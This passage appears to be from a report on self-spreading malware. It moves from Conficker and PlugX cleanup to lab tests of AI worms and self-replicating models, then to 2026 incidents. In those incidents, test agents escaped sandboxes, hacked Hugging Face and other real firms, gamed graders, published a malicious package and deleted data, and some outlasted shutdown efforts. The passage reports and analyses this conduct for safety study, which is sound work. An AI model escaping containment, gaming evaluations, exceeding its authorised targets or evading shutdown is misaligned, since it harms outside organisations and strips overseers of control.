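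These measures explain how many computers caught Conficker, but not how quickly owners got rid of it. Belarus had an above-average peak but the fastest decline of all. The researchers expected Conficker to disappear as people replaced old computers, but found only a weak link between the rate of replacement and the worm's rate of decline. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so the owners of infected computers were slower than average to upgrade.

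That fits the idea that neglect is concentrated among certain owners, as does the overlap between Conficker and GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole bank logins. Over six weeks in late 2014, 15% of the IP addresses in the GameOver Zeus sinkhole also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole, even though each botnet infected only a small share of broadband customers. Shared and changing addresses make the overlap uncertain, but comparing the lists day by day still gave 6%.

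### PlugX, a worm without an operator

Chinese hacking groups have used PlugX, a program for controlling computers remotely, for more than 15 years. In about 2020, one of them, known as Mustang Panda, made a version that copies itself onto USB drives. The worm hides the drive's files in a folder and shows the user a shortcut that opens the folder and runs the worm. The group apparently wanted to get files out of networks with no internet connection, but the worm spread much further. In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, Szappanos described outbreaks in Papua New Guinea and Ghana, about 10,000 miles apart.

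By September 2023 the group had given up the server address built into this version. Aimé and Meslay, who worked for the French security company Sekoia, took over the address for seven dollars and turned it into a sinkhole (*Unplugging PlugX*, 2024). Infected computers were soon sending it about 1,000 requests a second.

Over six months the sinkhole recorded more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries, but only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day. The six-month total counts many computers more than once, and the daily figure misses those that are switched off. Aimé and Meslay called the network "essentially a small botnet", but Sekoia told The Hacker News (2024) that PlugX had affected "several million victims", which looks like a count of addresses rather than computers.

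Whoever held the address could also control the infected computers, because this version of PlugX did not check who was sending its commands. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* quotes Sekoia's warning that anyone who took over or intercepted the server's traffic could use the machines for new crimes. Conficker's signed updates had prevented this kind of takeover.

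Sekoia found two ways to remove the worm. The first used PlugX's built-in command to delete itself, which cleaned the computer but left the worm on any USB drive. The second sent a small cleaning program that also repaired any USB drive plugged in at the time. Neither could reach unplugged drives or computers without an internet connection, and the second meant rearranging files on other people's drives. Aimé and Meslay considered the worm "nearly unstoppable" because of how it spreads.

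The company did not want to send commands to strangers' computers itself, so it offered the tools to governments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data, 22 showed interest in removing the worm, and ten went ahead, mostly with the simpler command. France began in July 2024. The US operation ran from August 2024 to 3 January 2025. It cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

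The international campaign sent 59,475 removal commands or programs to 5,539 addresses, almost 11 per address. Some of these addresses probably belonged to offices with many infected computers. Some computers may also have caught the worm again from a USB drive and needed repeated cleaning. The two cases look the same in the logs. It is also unclear whether the 5,539 include the American computers. If they do, fewer than 1,300 are left for the other nine countries, but heise online's *Botnet Plug-X* reports that France alone cleaned several thousand.

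In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, an FBI agent wrote in December 2024 that the FBI had been disinfecting US computers at a consistent rate since August. If it had been working through a fixed set of computers that all connected regularly, the rate should have dropped. Perhaps many of them were rarely online, or USB drives were infecting computers about as fast as the FBI cleaned them.

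### Cleaning computers whose owners do nothing

Notices through internet providers raise the fewest legal problems, because only the owner changes anything on the computer. Sinkhole operators pass their logs to national response teams, which notify the providers, which notify their customers. Any of these parties can fail to act. Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings about Conficker and that other customers' computers were reinfected soon after cleaning. Licensing rules also kept the providers from distributing removal tools, so they had to send customers to several websites.

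Germany relied on notices for PlugX, although heise online says the country's information-security office knew from experience that very few people act on them. The federal police said they lacked the power to send the command that deletes PlugX, but in 2021 they had taken the more intrusive step of putting their own program on computers infected with Emotet. The security office may have seen little need for anything stronger than notices, since it described the number of German infections in January 2025 as very low.

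Court-approved remote deletion doesn't require a computer's owner to act. In the United States, an amended rule of criminal procedure lets one judge issue a warrant covering hacked computers in five or more court districts. The FBI used the rule in April 2021 to seek permission to remove back doors from Microsoft Exchange mail servers, according to court papers from the U.S. Department of Justice (2021).

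For PlugX, the FBI obtained nine such warrants, and the one it requested in December lasted 14 days. The warrants allowed it to delete the worm but not to copy people's files. The FBI had tested the deletion command and found that it did not affect other programs or files. It also got permission to delay telling the owners, because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change the malware. Owners were to learn of the operation later, through their internet providers and public announcements.

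The main legal objection is that police alter thousands of computers whose owners aren't suspected of a crime and can't object beforehand. A judge reviews the plan but must rely largely on the FBI's own tests. A faulty command could damage many machines at once, including some that run medical or industrial equipment. Cleaning computers in other countries is also difficult, so Sekoia's system let each government choose which networks in its own country to clean.

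Remote deletion also has technical limits. It requires a working command channel and malware that accepts commands from the police, and it reaches only infected computers that connect to that channel. In the first three and a half weeks of the Emotet operation, about 2,000 American computers received the police file, but thousands of others with recent infections did not, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2021). Deleting malware doesn't fix the weakness that allowed the infection.

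**Counter-worms** can remove an infection without the owner's help or a command channel, because they break in much as the original worm did. Welchia appeared in August 2003, a week after Blaster, and used the same Windows flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch, and was programmed to remove itself in 2004. But its search for more computers flooded networks with traffic, disrupting check-in at Air Canada and much of the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network.

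Welchia caused damage because a counter-worm has to search about as aggressively as the fast worm it is trying to overtake, which puts a similar load on the network. CRClean, an unreleased program against Code Red II, would have avoided most of that load by waiting for infected machines to contact it. It would still have changed and perhaps restarted computers that its author had never tested it on, and under the Morris ruling the author could have been liable for any damage.

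### Software that resists removal

Conficker resisted removal, but its methods stayed the same after its authors stopped revising it in 2009. Asghari and colleagues chose it partly for this reason, since its decline reflects what owners did rather than a contest with an attacker. The half-life of 77 weeks therefore applies to software that nobody is improving. Software that changed whenever a removal tool started to work could last longer, but there is no way to estimate how much longer from the Conficker data.

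Sinkholes would also measure such software poorly. They count only copies that keep contacting the old address or domain names, so a copy that switched to a new channel would disappear from the logs just as a deleted one would. Conficker machines that moved from version B to version C stopped looking up version B's domain names, and defenders could follow them only because they had worked out version C's list.

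How long software lasts on a machine depends partly on whether the owner notices it, as well as on how well it resists removal. Conficker and PlugX rarely gave owners a reason to look for them. An AI model able to plan its own attacks would need expensive, specialised processors, and their owners would probably notice if something else was using them. The model might therefore have a shorter half-life on those machines than Conficker had on the ones it infected, even if the model were much better at resisting removal.

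## Laboratory tests of worms and self-copying systems driven by AI

In all the outbreaks described so far, people chose how the worm would get into computers, and only people could add new methods. AI models can now find flaws, write exploits and install software, so researchers have begun testing whether a worm could do this work itself. They ran the tests on machines they controlled and usually made at least one step much easier than it would be on a real network.

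### Early tests of copying

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had copied themselves when told to. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, one succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine. The models had to deal with missing files and conflicting software, sometimes by restarting the machine, but they did not have to break into anything. In a second Fudan study, in 2025, a smaller model succeeded 70% of the time, again with direct access to the machine that received the copy.

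Ordinary programs have copied themselves since the 1970s, so copying alone is a weak sign of danger. But copying itself is harder for a language model, which has to move many gigabytes of weights and then install and start the software that runs them.

*RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers more of what a runaway system would need. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, test obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights, running copies on new computers and staying there for long periods. The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, although they could do many of the steps involved and were improving fast.

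One of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each task. Ten attempts are generous, because an intruder that fails nine times on a real network may be noticed. Separate scores also don't measure how often a model would complete the whole sequence. For example, a model that completed each of ten steps 90% of the time would finish all ten only about a third of the time.

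### Worms made of text

The term "AI worm" can also refer to a piece of text. A language model receives its instructions and its data in the same form, so an AI assistant can mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction. A prompt worm uses this to make the assistant copy the worm's text into new messages, and other assistants that read those messages do the same. Morris II and AgentWorm are laboratory examples. Guan and colleagues, who call Morris II "RAGworm", describe how it spread among email assistants that look up stored messages and forward them.

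A prompt worm is closer to Melissa, the email worm, than to a runaway AI. It infects AI systems but doesn't copy them, and it needs no processors of its own. Its text is as fixed as any older worm's code. A company that runs an email assistant could protect all its users at once by changing how the assistant handles incoming messages. Nobody could do the same against a worm that runs its own model on stolen machines.

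### A worm that plans each attack

Guan and colleagues built a worm that runs its own model, an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre processor. They released the worm on one machine in a simulated company network of 33 machines, including Linux and Windows computers and small connected devices. The researchers had planted at least one weakness on each machine. These included documented software flaws, such as the one that EternalBlue attacks, and mistakes that no patch can fix, such as default passwords. The worm had no list of the machines or their weaknesses.

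In 15 week-long runs without human intervention, the worm gained administrator control of an average of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4. Those copies made further copies, for about five generations in a typical run. The researchers write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Their figure seems to come from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm correctly identified.

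The worm found the right weakness in 82% of individual attacks but took control in only 44%. In two-thirds of the failures, it picked a suitable method but wrote faulty code. It did better across the whole network because different copies kept trying the same machines. The chances of success on repeated tries can't have been independent, since about ten machines had still not been compromised after a week. If they had been independent, three tries at 44% each would have given an 82% chance of at least one success. Repeated failures would also raise alarms on a well-defended network.

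The researchers also set up three more machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, which the model could not have learned about in training, and gave the worm public information about them. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Conficker's developers needed weeks to produce each new version, but this worm could use a new flaw without a new version once it was given information about it.

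However, other people had discovered those flaws. The worm also had a document with working exploit instructions for two of them, and it succeeded more often on those two (28 of 40 attempts) than on the third (13 of 27). The researchers expect that such a worm could incorporate new flaws within hours of their publication. That seems possible, but in the experiment the researchers supplied the information themselves.

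People also contributed much of the worm's skill in other ways. A language model of this size loses track of what it has discovered and repeats attacks that have already failed, so the researchers wrote software to record its findings, make it abandon failing approaches and give it guidance suited to each situation. They also wrote tools for copying the worm, because the model kept making errors when it tried to install itself unaided. With those tools, the worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over.

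A few times, the worm rewrote its own code after an attack or a copying attempt failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers therefore checked each infected machine independently instead of trusting the worm's logs, and they kept the network isolated using safeguards outside the machines the worm could control.

### Whose processors did the worm use?

Guan and colleagues describe a worm that runs on stolen computing power. The week-long runs did not fully test this, because the researchers had only 30 processors and wanted to run several copies of the network at once. Instead, all the worm's copies sent their queries to a shared pool of computing power that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured machine with a suitable processor in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers have therefore shown that the worm can spread and that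 it can set up its model on captured machines, but they have not shown a week-long outbreak that ran entirely on captured hardware.

The researchers acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm seem to spread faster than it otherwise would. If a worm started with only one suitable processor, many of its copies would have to wait for answers from that processor.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network, and each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, although the standard model of worm spread predicts exponential growth. A fixed supply of processors might explain the difference, since additional copies would mostly wait longer for processing time. Whatever the reason, the earlier estimate of a roughly two-day doubling time comes from this small network and may not apply to a large one.

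The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had a weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers call this flat layout a worst case for the defenders. But they also deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, which an attacker would include. The study is a preprint under peer review, and the researchers withheld many details to make the worm harder to rebuild.

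Nicolas Papernot, who led the team, told AFP in an interview published by The Standard that AI makes neglected machines worth attacking. A human intruder wouldn't bother with a rarely used laptop in a basement, but an automated attacker can use it as a base for reaching more valuable targets. He also pointed out that a person still launches the agent.

### Copying a whole model from server to server

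In May, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a test of the part that Guan and colleagues had made easiest. Palisade told AI agents to break into a web server, find its login details and install a complete language model there. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

The models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not copy themselves because those companies keep the weights on their own systems, so the models installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, instead. The Qwen models copied their own weights.

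| Model | What it copied | Success when it attempted the task | Success including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0% | 0% |
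| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The researchers report rates that exclude refusals. This is reasonable for estimating what a determined attacker could do with an open-weight model, since further training can remove its tendency to refuse. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so the lower rate, which includes refusals, better reflects what an ordinary user would have achieved.

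Some differences in the table could be due to chance. For example, Qwen3.6-27B did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, but each model had fewer than 50 attempts. The two also used different supporting software. The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is too large to be due to chance.

That rise came from the steps after the break-in, where the older models had failed to move the weights and get the copied model running. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in every run they attempted, and Opus 4.6 did so in 97%. Guan and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which the attack was the main difficulty and copying caused little trouble. Palisade used simple targets and left the installation to the model, while Guan and colleagues used varied targets and supplied tools for the installation. Neither study tested how well a model does when both the attack and the installation are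 hard.

The 81% also applies to only one generation. Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model, so the next attack would depend on Qwen's abilities. The researchers tested this by starting new attacks from servers that earlier agents had set up. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of first attacks, 9% of attacks from the second server and 6% from the third, not counting refusals. Each stage involved a different security flaw, so the decline doesn't prove that copies get worse. The agents took control of the later servers more often than the first, but had more trouble installing the model. At 6%, a copy would have to try about 16 servers on average to produce one more copy.

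### The chain across four countries

The researchers also tested a chain of self-copying outside their laboratory, on servers they rented in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the Canadian server. It broke into the American server and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the Finnish server. The copy in Finland then spread to the server in India. Each server had a different flaw. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

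The chain shows that copies can keep going without help, but one successful run isn't enough to estimate how often they would. Each of the three servers it attacked had one simple flaw, no defences and a suitable processor, and the researchers had arranged for every copy to find the next server under a name given in the instruction. They acknowledge that real web servers rarely store login details where these ones did. They also expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough, which they did not test.

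Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who did not take part, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reproduces comments in which he accepted that the result was probably a first, but said it might look far less alarming on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also thought an attacker that sent 100 gigabytes across a network for every new victim would be easy to notice.

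O'Reilly's second point is strong for an ordinary office but weaker for the machines that could host a copy, which mostly belong to organisations that work with AI and routinely move files of that size. Some agents also downloaded the weights from a public website, unprompted, instead of sending them from the previous victim. But a server that starts running an unknown model, or sends 119 gigabytes to an unfamiliar machine abroad, should still stand out to anyone monitoring it.

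The researchers reply that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need ten days to detect an intruder. This comparison assumes a steady supply of easy targets, as does Palisade's public simulator. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator projects what would happen if agents spread as effectively in the real world as in the tests. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, other experts said they worried less about AI acting on its own than about criminals using agents to automate known techniques. The tests don't contradict this view, because the researchers told every agent what to do.

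### Could household devices run the model?

The worms in both studies need processors that few homes have. On 12 October, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published the report *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. The team looked at cheap connected devices, which are often badly secured. Its tests used different models for different parts of the job. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the tests in detail.

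To test whether such devices could run a model, the team split one across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced a token (a word or part of a word) about every two and a half seconds. In a separate test, a model with 9 billion parameters set itself up on eight of nine kinds of hardware, from small developer boards to data-centre processors.

The spreading test used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. An agent run by GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, started on one device and had to find the others, enter them and set up a model on each. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

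GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each simulated device. Scripps News described GLM-5.2 as copying itself, which is not quite accurate, because it has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for those devices. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The defenders could therefore have stopped the outbreak by switching off one server, as they can with the simplest botnets.

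The team thinks this gap could close soon. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that small models could already manage the separate steps but struggled to do them all in order. Anthropic expects models of around 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. The projection relies on a general index of AI ability, so it assumes that skill at spreading improves at the same pace as general ability. Even so, a model of 26 billion parameters needed 15 of the TV boxes to run.

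### How fast a worm on TV boxes would spread

Anthropic estimates that, at the speed of the TV boxes, the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new host, and the 26-billion-parameter model would need 71 to 150 hours. Anthropic therefore expects "a doubling time of days", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*.

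If infections doubled every 28 hours, one infected device would become two million in about 25 days. This is the best case for the worm, in which no attempt fails and every copy immediately finds another victim. At 150 hours per doubling, it would take over four months. Tom's Hardware objects that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of an agent's work, even at the fastest setup speed. The arithmetic is right, but that total adds up work the copies would do at the same time.

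A stronger objection is that the worm would gain little computing power. Anthropic calculated that a network the size of Kimwolf, with two million devices, would have about the same capacity as 40 Nvidia H100 processors, which would fit in five ordinary AI servers. Whoever controlled the network could still use it to flood websites with traffic, as Kimwolf's operators did, but that wouldn't require a language model on each device.

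Anthropic left the simulated devices without passwords, which made breaking in trivial. This is less artificial than it sounds, because many cheap devices are that exposed, and Kimwolf spread among them. But the test provides almost no evidence about whether the agent could have overcome even basic security. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), the researchers also called their estimate of such a worm's speed and reach rough, because it rests on one type of gadget and one past botnet.

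Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the findings were unsurprising and matched other recent work, but that nobody had independently verified them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject. Critics in the White House and Silicon Valley accuse it of encouraging fear and regulation to hold back smaller rivals, and the tests used models that anyone can download. This interest is a good reason to have someone else repeat the measurements, though it doesn't justify dismissing them.

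### Notes passed from copy to copy

In another of Anthropic's tests, each new copy inherited notes from earlier attempts. Scripps News reports that the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A classic worm's copies, by contrast, repeat the same mistakes, as Conficker's did with their faulty random search.

The improvement came from the notes, with no human rewriting the program between generations. But the 84% figure is for the best later generation, and it is unclear from these figures whether the gains would continue on unfamiliar machines. The copies in the study by Guan and colleagues also shared what they learned, including passwords. Defenders beat some peer-to-peer botnets with false addresses, and false notes might work similarly against copies that trust one another's notes.

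Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that such a system would be unstoppable. "Turn the power off and it goes away," he told Scripps News, and he accused AI companies of using talk of rogue systems to avoid responsibility. He is right about any single device, but the owner has to know which device to switch off, and many owners of computers infected with Conficker never knew. Schneier himself says that people can't tell whether their devices are safe, and that many can be fixed only by throwing them away.

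Anthropic suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic instead, since a TV box has little reason to download several gigabytes of model weights. A provider can see such a download without the owner's help. This method would work less well if most infected devices held no model and only sent short prompts to a few that did.

### Which limits of earlier worms still apply

The clearest change is that a worm no longer has to rely on a fixed set of exploits. The machines that Guan and colleagues attacked had many different weaknesses, and the researchers did not have to write a separate exploit for each. In the earlier calculation, where a machine is safe only if its owner has fixed all k flaws, the worm's author no longer sets k before release, and the flaws can include mistakes for which no patch exists. The worm still failed on almost a third of the machines, so its range of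 exploits is wide but unreliable and limited.

Cutting a worm's author off from the infected machines would also achieve less than it did against Conficker. A worm that runs an open-weight model on those machines doesn't need its author to send new methods, and the company that made the model can't switch the model off.

None of the three tests included defenders who fought back. Apart from the few occasions when the worm rewrote its own code, the tests mostly measured the ability to handle different machines. This is easier than what Conficker's creators did, which was to respond to people who were changing the network to stop their worm. An AI worm may be able to respond in this way too, but these experiments provide little evidence either way.

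An AI worm also wastes far more time than older worms on machines it can't enter. Suppose the number of infected machines doubles every two days when every machine is vulnerable. If only one in ten were vulnerable, and each failed attack took as long as a successful one, the doubling time would be about 20 days. An infected machine would then take about a month, on average, to infect another. At a company that finds intruders in ten days and removes them promptly, the worm would die out.

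Many homes and small businesses never look for intruders, so a slow worm could last much longer there. But few of their machines can run a capable model. Guan and colleagues' design partly solves this by letting weak machines use the model running on strong ones. Defenders would then need to find the relatively few strong machines first, though the worm could keep spreading from any they missed.

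Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid worm that would avoid much of the delay. Ordinary code would do the routine work at an ordinary worm's speed, and the worm would call a model only when something unexpected happened. It would need far fewer processors than the worms in these tests, and a doubling time measured in days would no longer be a reliable guide to how quickly it could spread.

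## Incidents in which AI agents or AI-assisted malware reached outside systems

In 2026, AI agents being tested by their developers broke into real companies' systems several times. Nobody had told the agents to attack those companies. In the best-documented case, in July, agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

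OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, without open internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, was involved to a lesser extent.

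Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents looked for ways to cheat. They found flaws in a shared service inside OpenAI's network and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then got into Hugging Face using login details that people had left exposed online and weaknesses in the site's systems.

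The best count of the agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access to several groups of machines.

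OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

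### Nine days to find the source

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's machines |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that are attacking its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face |
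| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to a system of AI agents but could not identify the model or its owner. To analyse over 17,000 recorded events, the company first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the material because it looked like an attack. It then used GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that directed the spreading in Anthropic's test on simulated household devices.

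OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins because of the break-in.

OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the shared service to communicate. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After discovering on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of the service, staff took it offline and rebuilt it. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

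### What stopped the agents

Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The researchers don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, then removed what the attackers had installed, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It did this without knowing where the agents were running.

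The agents were running on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI, they stole login details, data and code, but its account doesn't describe any agent copying a model's weights to another machine. On Hugging Face's machines, they installed a small program that checked for new orders every five seconds. This worked much like a botnet, with the agents as its operators. Hugging Face described "self-migrating command-and-control", which presumably means that the route for these orders kept moving, not that a model did.

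OpenAI could stop the agents by ending their runs because the models stayed on its own computers. Its staff began doing so on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert. By 23 July they had reportedly shut down everything that used the same family of research models, but on 29 July, ten days after the shutdown began, they found one more version still running. It took this long even though OpenAI had full authority over the machines, whereas no central authority could act for the owners of computers infected with Conficker.

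OpenAI's ability to switch off its agents did not end the attack on Hugging Face, because the company didn't know they were responsible until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. That ability did help on 19 July, when the agents were attacking OpenAI itself. But by then some of them had gained administrator control over part of the company's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Agents with that much access might be able to obstruct a shutdown. A developer's control over agents on its own servers therefore depends on keeping them out of the systems that manage those servers.

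### Adaptation without a new version

Conficker's developers took two to seven weeks to respond to each new defence. OpenAI's agents regained internet access within two days of the rebuilt service going online, through a different, previously unknown flaw. They adapted without a person writing a new version, and did so on a company's working systems rather than a network built for an experiment.

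OpenAI had unintentionally contributed to this ability by training the research model while agents could still use the first message board and the earlier route to the internet. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that models had sometimes earned rewards for exploiting flaws in their surroundings, and that they did so more often as training went on. The agents that started work on 7 July may therefore have been looking for a way out from the beginning, rather than reacting to the repairs.

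Stopping an agent also did not undo its work. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator control. Emotet returned in a similar way through TrickBot. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas they had used for messages.

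### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first three incidents on 30 July, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. All four happened in tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test machines and left them connected. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to break through anything to get online.

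| Model | What it broke into | When | When Anthropic found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems of outside organisations | January 2026 | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional one | Between April and July | 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's database, after publishing a malicious software package | Between April and July | 24 July |
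| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Between April and July | 24 July |

The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months. The earliest of the others dates from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* notes that Anthropic hasn't given a date for the malicious package, so outsiders can't work out the delay in that case. Two of the three organisations in the July disclosure hadn't noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

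Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a group of runs that also had internet access. It later searched about 481 million records from many kinds of testing and training, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. But it was looking for signs of internet access long after the attacks, which live monitoring could have caught as they happened.

### The package that ran on 15 systems

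Mythos 5 read in a document that employees of the fictional company would install a Python package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with the same name and published it on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

In July, Anthropic identified one of the 15 as a security company's scanner. It later wrote that all 15 probably belonged to security companies, which install new packages to inspect them. The number therefore reflects how many companies inspect new packages more than how far the attack could have spread. The package still did harm, because one scanner leaked login details that Mythos 5 used to enter the scanner owner's live database.

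The package did not copy itself into other packages, so it was not a worm. The model had to carry out each further step of the attack, and it was preparing another package when its session ran out of time. Anthropic says that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" in any of the first three incidents, and that each of the four attacks involved one copy of a model working alone. Anthropic has not yet studied the January incident as closely as the others.

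Only the internal research model stopped because it recognised that its target was real. That may have been luck, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same record. Opus 4.7 also recognised that it was attacking a real company, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic also tested whether a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task would stop Mythos 5. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came just before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. A written instruction to an AI agent is therefore a much weaker limit than the target checks in Stuxnet's code, because the instruction's effect can fade within a single session.

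### Companies reporting on themselves

Most information about these incidents comes from the companies that caused them, and their first accounts can be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' behaviour, because Claude had written that it thought the internet was a simulation. The later assessment withdrew that explanation and called the behaviour reckless.

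Anthropic changed its mind partly because of a comparison. It showed other copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received during the attack, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the responses as evidence of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly interpreted incoming evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps. The model could therefore recognise the signs but had mostly explained them away. One of Anthropic's new automated monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the attack because it accepted the same explanations.

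Wijk and colleagues provide an outside check on OpenAI, within limits the two sides agreed on. OpenAI chose which dates they could study and could remove unpublished information from their report. They say that, apart from the removals marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. The agreement did not cover the extent of the security breach, so their work can't rule out that model weights left OpenAI, although nothing in the published accounts suggests that any did.

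METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and to records from outside the periods in question. Other developers may have had similar incidents without finding them, since Anthropic looked for its own only after OpenAI's public disclosure. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, for which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

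### Shai-Hulud and malware that queries AI models

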